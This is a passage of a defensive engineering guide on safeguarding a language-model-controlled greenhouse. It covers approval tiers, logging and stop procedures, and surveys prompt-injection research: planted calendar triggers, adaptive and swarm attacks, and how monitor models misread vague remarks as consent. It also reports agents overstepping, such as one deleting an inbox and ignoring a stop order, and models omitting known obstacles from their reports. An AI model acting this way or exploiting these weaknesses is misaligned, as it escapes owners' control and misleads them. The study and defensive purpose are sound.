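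A short program that applied the rules directly scored 15, as expected, since the same rules had produced the answer key. But when a builder can already write the rule down, using a language model to apply it adds only a chance of error. The checker should read the sensors directly, because a reading that passes through the model may be false.

Fixed rules work less well when a few numbers can't describe the danger. In tests of robot commands, *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) found that simple constraint checks let through 26 to 39% of unsafe commands. Checkers based on language models let through none, but they blocked so many safe tasks that the researchers considered them impractical. Limits on litres and degrees cover most of what can go wrong with the greenhouse's pump and heater, but a kitchen robot can do harm in too many ways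 for a short list of limits.

### The cost in flexibility

Tight limits also block good decisions. If a heatwave raises the beds' needs to 80 litres a day, the model may order the right amount, but the controller stops at 60. The Korean plant had the same problem when one task was to warm a room by 0.6 °C. Each degree added to the supply air warmed the room by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, so the 3 °C limit on total change allowed a rise of about 0.5 °C. This was enough to enter the target band but not to reach its middle, and one agent kept requesting further increases until the software ended the run.

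The owner can raise the greenhouse's quota to 80 litres in July and lower it again in September. With the higher quota, an attacker could give the beds twice their normal water every day, which may harm the plants but would not flood the greenhouse. The model should not be able to raise the quota itself, however good its reasons sound, because an attacker could write a post that gives it equally convincing reasons.

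As the limits get tighter, the system behaves more like an ordinary timer and thermostat, and there is less reason to use a model. *Mímir* suggests that a model can still be useful within limits. Its system had a cost score of 101, compared with 134 for a fixed rule that watered when the soil had lost half its usable water, and it used about a quarter as much water. However, a simulator and a conventional program made the final choice each day, and the main comparison does not include the same system without a language model.

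## Choosing which actions a person must confirm

The controller's limits block extreme commands, but not bad decisions within the permitted range. If the model proposes five more litres for bed 2 on a hot afternoon, the soil may be dry or the sensor may be faulty. The owner can find out by looking at the bed. A confirmation step requires a person to approve a proposed action before the software carries it out. It works only if that person is attentive, so the builder should require it for only a few actions.

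### Three groups of actions

The builder can sort the model's possible actions into three groups: carry out, ask first and never allow. For each action, the builder considers the worst result that the limits still permit and applies these rules:

1. Never allow an action that could injure someone, do lasting harm before anyone could step in, or weaken a safeguard. A person who approved it by mistake would have no chance to correct the error.
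2. Carry out an action if its effects are small or easy to reverse.
3. Ask first about everything else.
4. If the model has read untrusted text during the run, treat "carry out" as "ask first" and "ask first" as "never allow", unless the action would be acceptable if a stranger chose it.

The order in which rules are checked matters because one call can match several of them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also recommends checking prohibitions first, then permissions, and asking a person to confirm only the remaining actions.

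| Action in the greenhouse | Worst result within the limits | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Timed run waters a bed for up to 60 seconds, once a day | 10 litres wasted | Carry out |
| Timed run sets a temperature from 15 to 22 °C | Slower growth or a slightly higher bill | Carry out |
| Public post changes the lamp's colour | An ugly colour | Carry out |
| Timed run gives a bed 30 extra seconds of water | Waterlogged soil, if it happens every day | Ask first |
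| Timed run sets 12 to 15 °C or 22 to 25 °C | Stressed plants or a high bill after some days | Ask first |
| Run that has read a supplier's email sets 15 to 22 °C | The sender chooses the temperature | Ask first |
| Run that has read a public post uses the pump or heater | A stranger chooses when they run | Never allow |
| Model moves the vent directly | A crushed hand within seconds | Never allow |
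| Model changes a limit, a permission or who can approve | Later mistakes go unchecked | Never allow |

The timed run could previously set any temperature from 12 to 25 °C, but the owner now has to approve the two ends of that range.

The greenhouse treats public posts more strictly than rule 4 requires. Under that rule, a post asking for water could trigger a request for the owner's approval. A hundred posts could mean a hundred requests, and the owner might approve one just to make them stop.

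*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that run scientific computing jobs. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because changing its own settings there could alter its permissions. It always needs approval to submit a job, even if the user has turned off confirmations for routine commands.

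### What the owner should see

European payment rules are a useful model because they also cover remote approval of individual actions. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a payment provider must show the customer the amount and the payee. The customer's approval produces a code that works only once and becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes.

A confirmation request for the greenhouse could read:

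> Should the pump water bed 2 for 30 seconds (about 5 litres)? Bed 2 has had 10 litres in the past 24 hours, so this would bring it to its 15-litre limit. The 2 p.m. timed run, which read no outside text, proposed this. You can approve or refuse until 2.30 p.m. If you do not answer, the pump stays off.

Ordinary software should write this message from the actual tool call, because a mistaken or hijacked model could describe 30 seconds of water and order 60. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for agents that handle airline bookings and shop orders. Software outside the agent displays the exact call and any important consequences the call does not show. For example, a customer who pays a $348 fare with a non-refundable $500 certificate loses the remaining $152, and has to approve that loss too. The greenhouse message includes the bed's running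 total for the same reason.

Across three models, their full system made agents' actions safer than other checks did. But another language model played the customer, so the tests do not show how carefully people would read such a message.

The message should also leave out the model's own explanation. In the "auto mode" of the programming assistant Claude Code, a second model approves or blocks commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second model does not receive the agent's explanations, so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. The same precaution makes sense for a human approver. If the owner needs a reason for the extra water, the software can add the soil reading and the forecast temperature.

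A confirmation prompt can still mislead the person who reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of 290 incident reports to prompts that did not make a command's effects clear.

The confirmation request should reach the owner through the home platform's app, where strangers cannot write and the model cannot press buttons. An agent that could operate the owner's phone might approve its own request. The payment rules similarly require that if a thief obtains one security element, such as a password, the others remain reliable.

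Each approval should cover one action. Just before starting the pump, the software should check the soil and the bed's total again, and cancel if the situation has changed. Wang and colleagues also repeat their checks just before acting, but note that something could still change between the last check and the action. In the greenhouse, the controller's 15-litre limit protects against such a change.

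A refusal should also cover later, similar requests. Otherwise, after the owner refuses 30 seconds of water, the model might send a request for 25. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the person could not tell whether it was still within the boundary they had set. The greenhouse software should therefore block all further requests for extra water on that bed until the next day.

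### Why "thanks" is not consent

In the calendar attack on Gemini, the boiler came on when the user typed "thanks". Nassi and colleagues show that another planted invitation, which made a phone join a video call, also used "sure" and "great" as triggers. People say "sure" in answer to many questions, so the word alone does not identify which action they mean.

Wang and colleagues accept only the exact word "CONFIRM" in reply to the displayed action, so an ordinary "yes" does not authorise it. An answer to a different question does not authorise an action either. A traveller who gives a reason for cancelling a flight has not yet agreed to cancel it. If the owner replies "yes, very" to a question from the greenhouse model about whether bed 2 looks dry, the pump should stay off. A button in the app is safer than a special word, because planted text cannot activate it.

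A language model should not decide whether someone has consented. Anthropic tested auto mode's second model on 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted a dangerous action that went beyond the user's request, and the model allowed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated a vague remark as permission. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes but had not mentioned overwriting the project's history.

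When an action needs confirmation, software outside the model has to hold back the call until the approval arrives, because a model instructed to ask first may act without asking. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

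### How often to ask

If every scheduled run required approval, the owner would get 48 requests a day, 16 of them during eight hours of sleep. Requiring approval only for actions outside the preset limits might reduce that to two a week.

People who get many requests approve nearly all of them. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone do not show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

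Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 48 requests a day, the greenhouse owner would pass 50 prompts on the second day.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and an owner might take more care with real plants. But even early in a session, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so asking for confirmation less often is not enough by itself.

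What a request shows the user also seems to matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons other than safety, but they evidently think about them. In Yan's study, people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that proposed 18 actions in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the 34 participants who judged every action blocked 59.6% of those. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison with Anthropic's 13.6%, but both sets of results favour requests that describe effects over those that show commands.

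Users who tire of confirmation requests often switch them off. In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 had used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 incident reports to actions that went through automatically. When Claude connects to home devices through Home Assistant, it also asks before using a tool unless the user chooses to always allow it.

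Web browsers had a similar problem with warnings about insecure sites. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users click through more than 90% of these warnings without reading them, but the study they cite is about security analysts and their alarms, so the figure needs a better source. They also describe how researchers improved the warnings by simplifying the language, showing fewer of them and making the safe choice automatic. All three changes suit the greenhouse, where the safe choice is usually to leave the pump off.

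*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that software could learn from users and stop asking about actions they always approve. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If an owner spent two weeks approving extra water while half-asleep, the software would learn to stop asking. An action should therefore move to another group only when the owner deliberately moves it, not because the owner has repeatedly approved it.

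Letting people write their own rules did not solve the problem in Yan's study. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the software asked about actions beyond the original request, they approved two thirds of them. Including automatic decisions, this group blocked only about 40% of such actions. It saw fewer requests than the group that judged everything, so fatigue from the number of prompts cannot explain the difference.

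The actions were simulated, and some participants joined the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, so the evidence is limited. Still, the 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unwanted actions without anyone having to decide again. Any action the greenhouse owner cannot imagine approving should go in the "never allow" group.

Small actions can also add up. The European payment rules let a customer make remote payments of up to €30 without the full check, as long as the payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Similarly, the model could adjust the greenhouse temperature between 15 and 22 °C without asking until the heater had used 100 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $30 at the price assumed earlier. The software would then ask the owner whether to continue. If the owner did not answer, it would set the target to 15 °C but leave the heating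 on.

### Countdowns, notices and undo buttons

Nassi and colleagues describe three alternatives to asking the user first. The assistant can show a countdown with a cancel button before it acts, tell the user afterwards, or offer a way to reverse the action.

| Method | If the owner does not respond | Suitable for | Not enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The action does not happen | Extra water | A fault that needs a response in seconds |
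| Countdown with a cancel button | The action happens | Unusual actions while the owner is watching | Anything at night |
| Notice afterwards | The action has already happened | Routine watering | Harm within minutes |
| Undo button | The result remains | Temperature targets, the lamp | Water already on the beds |

The researchers excluded the countdown from their estimate of how much safeguards would reduce the risk, because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. They argue that most users are not security experts. They recommend the countdown only as a last resort, in case an attacker gets past the other safeguards. They also excluded notices and undo buttons, because these cannot prevent the original attack.

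However, the researchers did count confirmations, which also depend on the user. Unlike a countdown, a confirmation blocks the action if the user ignores it, but a user who approves by habit still lets the action through. If Gemini users approve requests as readily as Claude Code users do, the researchers' "unlikely" rating for the boiler attack with safeguards may be too low.

An undo button may also send a new physical command. In the researchers' example, an assistant opens the windows and the user presses a button to close them. Closing them does not remove a burglar who has already climbed in, and a motorised window or vent could trap someone's hand as it closes. The software should check an undo command the same way it checks any other.

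Notices can become as tiresome as requests for confirmation. For routine watering, one message each evening listing the litres given to each bed is enough. The owner can then notice a gradual rise in water use without reading four messages a day.

### When nobody can answer

If nobody answers a confirmation request sent at 2 a.m., the system should treat it as denied, and the plants have to be able to do without the requested action. In the greenhouse, the evening top-up and the frost thermostat keep working whether or not anyone answers. Claude Code follows the same default when it runs unattended. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, it denies calls that need approval unless the user has allowed them in advance.

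Before a short absence, the owner can approve a limited set of actions. The European payment rules similarly let one approval cover a batch of payments, but tie it to the total amount and the named payees. For a hot weekend, the owner could approve up to five extra litres a day for each of the four beds on Saturday and Sunday. The total would be at most 40 litres, within the controller's daily limits, and the permission would end on Sunday night.

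During a longer holiday, the neighbour with temporary access can answer requests instead. The software should send each request to only one person, because if two people receive it, each may assume that the other has checked the bed.

Some faults develop too fast to wait for a person's confirmation. If the air in the greenhouse is at 5 °C on a cold night, a request that stays open for 30 minutes could leave less than ten minutes to warm the greenhouse before it reaches freezing. The frost thermostat should therefore turn on the heating without confirmation.

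Actions that make a device safer should not wait for approval. If the builder gives the model a command to stop the pump early, the model can use it without asking, because the evening top-up will replace the missed water. Turning off the heating should need approval, since it could kill the plants in a frost.

### Shifting blame or checking serious actions

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that putting a "human in the loop" often shifts blame onto people who had little chance of preventing an accident. In 2018 an automated Uber car hit and killed a woman with a bicycle after failing to recognise her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues point out that people are generally ineffective backups to automation because they become complacent and lose track of what the machine is doing when they are not controlling it.

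A company selling greenhouse kits could shift blame in the same way by sending each grower 48 approval requests a day, then holding the grower responsible for approving the wrong one. The company could point to the grower's recorded approval, even though its own design had made a mistake likely.

Wang, Li and Tian agree that current approval systems work badly, but they consider human judgment indispensable. They argue that better models will make fewer mistakes, but that some information is available only from the user. For example, the owner may know that a friend is repairing the hose, while the sensors show only dry soil. They also point out that 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined in April 2026 asked people to approve actions as they arose, and that none relied on a language model alone to decide what was safe.

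The argument from industry practice has since weakened. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers, although the software still returns to manual approval if the second model blocks too many actions. That model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the company's study. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so combining both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

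Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had no private knowledge that could have helped them. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The study is good evidence against having people filter a long stream of routine commands, but weaker evidence against asking an owner to confirm a request that arrives twice a week and depends on something only the owner can check.

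The builder can also make that check harder to skip. Kroll and colleagues quote a safety principle from 1915 that a machine should be designed so that a worker has to perform any action essential to safety before going on. If approving extra water depends on someone looking at the bed, the owner could put the approval button beside the bed instead of in the app. This would prevent approval from elsewhere, but missing a request for five litres does little harm.

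Confirmations are therefore worth keeping for the few greenhouse actions in the "ask first" group, provided the builder plans for wrong answers. Mistakenly approving one of these actions wastes some water or adds to the heating bill. An action that could injure someone or kill the crop after one careless tap does not belong in this group.

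## Testing the system, watching it and stopping it

Before the greenhouse runs unattended, the builder has to check that its rules, limits and confirmations work. The safest order is to test with simulated devices, then with real hardware that cannot flood or heat anything, then in limited live use. The pass marks below suit the hypothetical greenhouse, but a device that could injure someone needs stricter ones.

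### Simulated devices

In the first stage of testing, software simulates the pump, heater and sensors. It accepts the same commands as the real controller, applies the same limits and returns plausible readings. The builder can test the worst cases without damaging equipment, and can simulate a day in minutes.

The builder should first run a script, without the model, that sends the worst calls it can, such as 6,000 seconds of water, a bed number of 5 or a target of 45 °C. The software or the controller has to refuse every one. Both follow fixed rules, so accepting even one of these calls means there is a fault to fix. The builder then puts the model back and deliberately causes the faults listed in the table.

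| Fault | How to create it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped connection | Cut the network after a pump command arrives but before the reply | The pump stops on time, and a resent command does not run twice |
| False reading | Hold the soil sensor at "dry" for a day, then at "wet" | Every bed gets between 7.5 and 15 litres a day |
| Duplicate trigger | Deliver one post 20 times, restart the software and deliver it again | The software counts one vote |
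| Flood of posts | Send 1,000 posts in a minute | The noon check runs on time |
| Silent model | Block the connection to the model's supplier | The fixed schedule takes over within 65 minutes |
| Planted text | Put an instruction in each source the model reads, one at a time | No command beyond the limits reaches a device, and no post reaches the pump or heater |

The builder should test whether instructions planted in the text the model reads, including device names, emails and its own saved notes, change its tool calls. This means running each case with and without the planted instruction and comparing the calls. The model's output varies between runs, so each pair needs several repeats.

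The round in which the planted text appears also matters. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to steer agents towards a malicious tool during a 20-round task. They tested the trigger in one round at a time, from the second to the last, with 20 runs for each. Simple wording worked on some larger models in early rounds but almost never after that, so the researchers developed wording that kept working for longer. A builder who tests planted text in only one round could easily miss a weakness.

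The test should also use the live system's standing instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026), a study of ten defences on five models, found that attacks were particularly effective when the user's task was vague. "Choose which of the four beds to water" is therefore a better instruction than "look after the plants".

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than its other recent models did, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The simulated greenhouse should therefore use realistic dates and readings, and its tools should not have names like "test_pump".

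### Real hardware with the load removed

In the second stage, the builder puts the end of the hose back into the tank so the pump recirculates the water. The builder also replaces the heater with a lamp and uses a foam tube in place of a hand in the vent. The heater and its thermal cut-out need a separate test with someone present.

Because the water returns to the tank, the tank's level never falls, and the builder has to test the float switch by hand. The soil also stays dry, so the model always has a reason to request more water, which makes this a good test of the daily limits.

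The greenhouse passes if a 60-second command delivers 9 to 11 litres, the pump stops when the builder freezes the controller, and the vent reverses when it touches the foam. It also has to run for a week, which contains 336 timed runs, without sending any device a command beyond the limits.

### Limited live use

The model then waters one bed for two weeks in mild weather, while a timer waters the other three. The heater's target temperature stays fixed. The tank holds 150 litres, and the float switch lets the pump use 100 of them. The software ignores posts at first, then accepts them from accounts on the allow-list, and finally opens the vote to the public.

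The system passes if its bed gets 7.5 to 15 litres of water every day, its plants look no worse than those in the other beds, and the owner can explain every alarm. The three timer-watered beds give a comparison that the tomato trial lacked, but one bed watered by the model is too few to show that it does better than a timer.

Some problems appear only once a system is in use. Anthropic added a 24-hour review before using its Mythos Preview model more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged later, in monitored use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* therefore argues that developers should rely more on staged deployment and live monitoring than on tests before release.

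### What to count

The builder should keep four counts separate. The results here are invented and come from 400 trials with planted text and 600 ordinary ones.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe commands the model issued | 12 in 400 trials (3%) |
| Unsafe commands that reached a device | 0 of the 12 |
| Useful work completed | 570 of 600 trials (95%) |
| False alarms | 9 correct commands refused in 600 trials (1.5%) |

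The second row is weak evidence that the limits work, because they were tested on only 12 unsafe commands. Limits that failed at random 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 12. The script that sends the worst calls tests the limits much more thoroughly.

Without the third count, a system that never ran the pump would get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues also recorded how often a system asked the user to decide. One of their set-ups avoided every wrong action by asking about all 17 video clips, which few users would tolerate.

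The counts should come from instruments. In the simulated kitchen, Nagaraja and colleagues separately counted the harmful actions the model attempted and those the simulator carried out. They used a program that read the simulator's state, because the model that judged whether tasks were complete could be wrong. In the greenhouse, the flow meter similarly measures the actual flow.

### What a clean test proves

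Suppose an attack has a true success rate of *p* and the builder runs *n* independent trials. The chance that none succeeds is

chance of a clean test = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 trials without a failure rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. It puts the highest plausible rate after *n* trials without a failure at about 3 ÷ *n*.

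| Clean trials | Rate still plausible | Successes at that rate, with 200 hostile posts a day | Time needed at 48 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6 a day | 2 days |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day | 6 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 5 days | 2 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 50 days | 20 months |

Running 30,000 trials is realistic only in a simulation. In the greenhouse's final design, a successful post could at most cast a false vote, change the lamp or pause the pump.

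The trials also have to differ. Sending the same sentence 300 times mostly measures the response to that sentence. A builder also learns little by repeating the test until it produces no failures, because a system with a 1% failure rate has a 63% chance of passing a 300-trial test at least once in 20 attempts. After a failure, the builder should fix the cause and restart the count with new texts.

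### Attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that live attacks resemble those in the test. Attackers break this assumption by changing their wording until something works.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's rules. In the original evaluations, attackers had success rates near zero against most of these defences. The researchers attacked them with programs that propose a text, score the system's response, keep the best versions and revise them. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

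One defence against prompt injection repeats the user's request after the outside text, and another marks which text to trust. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Keeping a defence secret gave little protection, since one that runs the model twice and compares the results failed 76% of the time against an attacker who did not know about it and 95% of the time against one who did.

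The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

Later studies also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones, but the gap was not always as large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

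A failed attack can also mean that the attacker was weak. In *RAISED* (2026), researchers tried to break a defence with an automatic attack tool. In most cases the tool had no partial success to build on, so it could not improve its attacks. The researchers drew no conclusion about adaptive attacks from these results.

### Success rates in late 2026

The best models now resist most prepared attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack worked in 129 browser scenarios, but by the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

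*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the same pattern for an earlier model. The score for indirect attacks matters more for the greenhouse, because strangers' text reaches it indirectly.

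Adaptive attacks succeed much more often. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind set 16 agents to work on each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and their best texts, and had up to 320 tries in total. The table shows the agents' success rates when run by Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested.

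| Model under attack | Broken within 150 tries | Broken within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The last three models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, which makes them attractive to hobbyists.

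When three weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios. By the rule of three, that result would put its failure rate below about 3%. A stronger attacker then succeeded in 13 scenarios with the same number of tries, so that limit applied only to the attackers tested.

These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because the researchers had switched off the Gemini models' external defences. The attacker's goal was also a harmless but irrelevant action, such as logging someone's vital signs, and a model might refuse something obviously malicious. However, that makes the test more realistic for the greenhouse, because "Run pump 1 for 60 seconds" also looks harmless.

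Attackers did much better when they could learn from earlier successes. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the strongest attacker in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started without known methods and could not save new ones, but in only 5% when it could save each method that worked and reuse it in later scenarios. Seeing the target's reasoning also helped attackers, so the greenhouse model's reasoning should not appear on a public page.

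The setting and the number of attempts also affect the result. VentureBeat reported that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6 never worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some situations are evidently much easier to attack than others, which an average success rate doesn't show.

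The greenhouse builder should therefore have someone who knows all the system's instructions and rules attack it in simulation. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes such a test for defences outside the model, including CaMeL. The attacker knows the policy and tries to forge the labels that show where data came from and to persuade the user to approve bad actions. A friend or a second model could attack the simulated greenhouse a few hundred times. The system passes if no command beyond the limits reaches a device, even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

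### What to log

A log has to let the owner follow one run from trigger to result. Each record carries the same run number.

| Step | What to save |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Type, time and ID, and which token the run used |
| Text read | An exact copy of everything the model received, with the source of each part |
| Model | The name and version that answered |
| Tool call | The command exactly as the model wrote it |
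| Approval, if any | Who answered, when and through which channel |
| Controller decision | Allowed or refused, the rule that applied and the limits in force |
| Sensor response | Water flow, tank level, soil moisture and air temperature, before and after |

Suppose bed 2 is soaked at 1 p.m. The log shows a timed run at noon with normal readings and a tool call for 60 seconds of watering, which the controller allowed. But the flow meter counted 25 litres, more than the pump should deliver in that time, so the pump's switch probably stuck on. If the controller had instead received a command with no matching tool call, the owner would suspect a stolen password.

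The log should include the name of the model that answered each request, because the model can change between requests. When Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security.

The model's own account of events cannot replace these records. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An attacker may also want the model to hide what it did. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

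The software should write the log to a separate computer where the model cannot edit it. The log will contain any text an attacker planted, so an owner who wants a model to analyse the log should use a model that has no tools.

### Which patterns should raise an alarm

| Pattern | Possible cause | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Water flows with no command active | Stuck switch, or someone using the controller directly | Cut the pump's power |
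| The pump runs but no water flows | Empty tank or blocked hose | Stop the pump |
| A pump or heater command arrives with the token for public posts | Planted text or a stolen token | Block the token |
| Five refused commands in a row | Faulty or hijacked model | Switch to the fixed schedule |
| A tool description or permission changes | Update or tampering | Stop the model |
| Many similar posts arrive from new accounts | Someone refining an attack | Ignore posts until the owner has looked |
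| Soil moisture does not change an hour after watering | Faulty sensor or loose hose | None |

The software also alerts the owner in every case. Most of these events should never happen in normal operation, which keeps false alarms rare. With 48 timed runs and 200 posts a day, a vaguer rule, such as "the model's answer looks unusual", would produce two or three false alarms daily even if it were wrong only 1% of the time.

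### The stopping procedure

If an alarm suggests an attack or an unexplained fault, the owner should work through these steps in order:

1. **Cut power or switch to manual.** Turn off the pump at the switch by the door. In cold weather, leave the frost thermostat and heater running unless the heater is the problem. This comes first because the pump moves ten litres a minute while the owner looks for a password.
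2. **Revoke credentials.** Cancel both tokens, the model's login to the home platform and its key from the supplier. Someone with a copied token can send commands without the model. Use a different device, in case an intruder controls the greenhouse's computer.
3. **Disable the triggers.** Turn off the timer and the connection to the social media account, and delete any scheduled tasks that the model created. Otherwise the next post or half-hour could start the model again.
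4. **Keep the logs.** Copy them, the saved notes and the original posts before restarting anything. Posts can disappear.
5. **Clear stored memory.** Delete the notes, conversation history and waiting posts, where planted text can remain, or restore a copy from before the first suspicious text.
6. **Retest before restarting.** Replay the incident with simulated devices, fix the cause and confirm that the same text now fails. Try reworded versions too, then repeat the hardware test and issue new tokens.

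While the model is off, the fixed schedule can water the beds if the pump and controller are working properly. Otherwise someone has to use a watering can. The owner should practise the procedure once and leave a printed copy by the switch, so that a neighbour can do at least the first step.

### When to test again

A new model needs the full set of simulated tests and a short hardware test, even if its published scores are better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an outside test of indirect injection. It also reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In the greenhouse, such a model might ignore a crude planted command but act on an email whose sender claims to be the owner. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 had become worse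 at resisting jailbreaks in some respects and adjusted it before release.

The builder should also run the simulated tests after changing the standing instructions, tool descriptions, permissions or home platform, or adding a new source of text, and run the hardware test after adding a new pump, valve or controller. Some suppliers update a model without changing its name, so the builder should choose a fixed version where possible and replay about 20 saved cases every day with simulated devices. A sudden change in the model's tool calls is a reason to stop the system and run the full tests.

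Even an unchanged system needs retesting every few months, because attackers improve. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself, but in only 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon with the same 150 tries.
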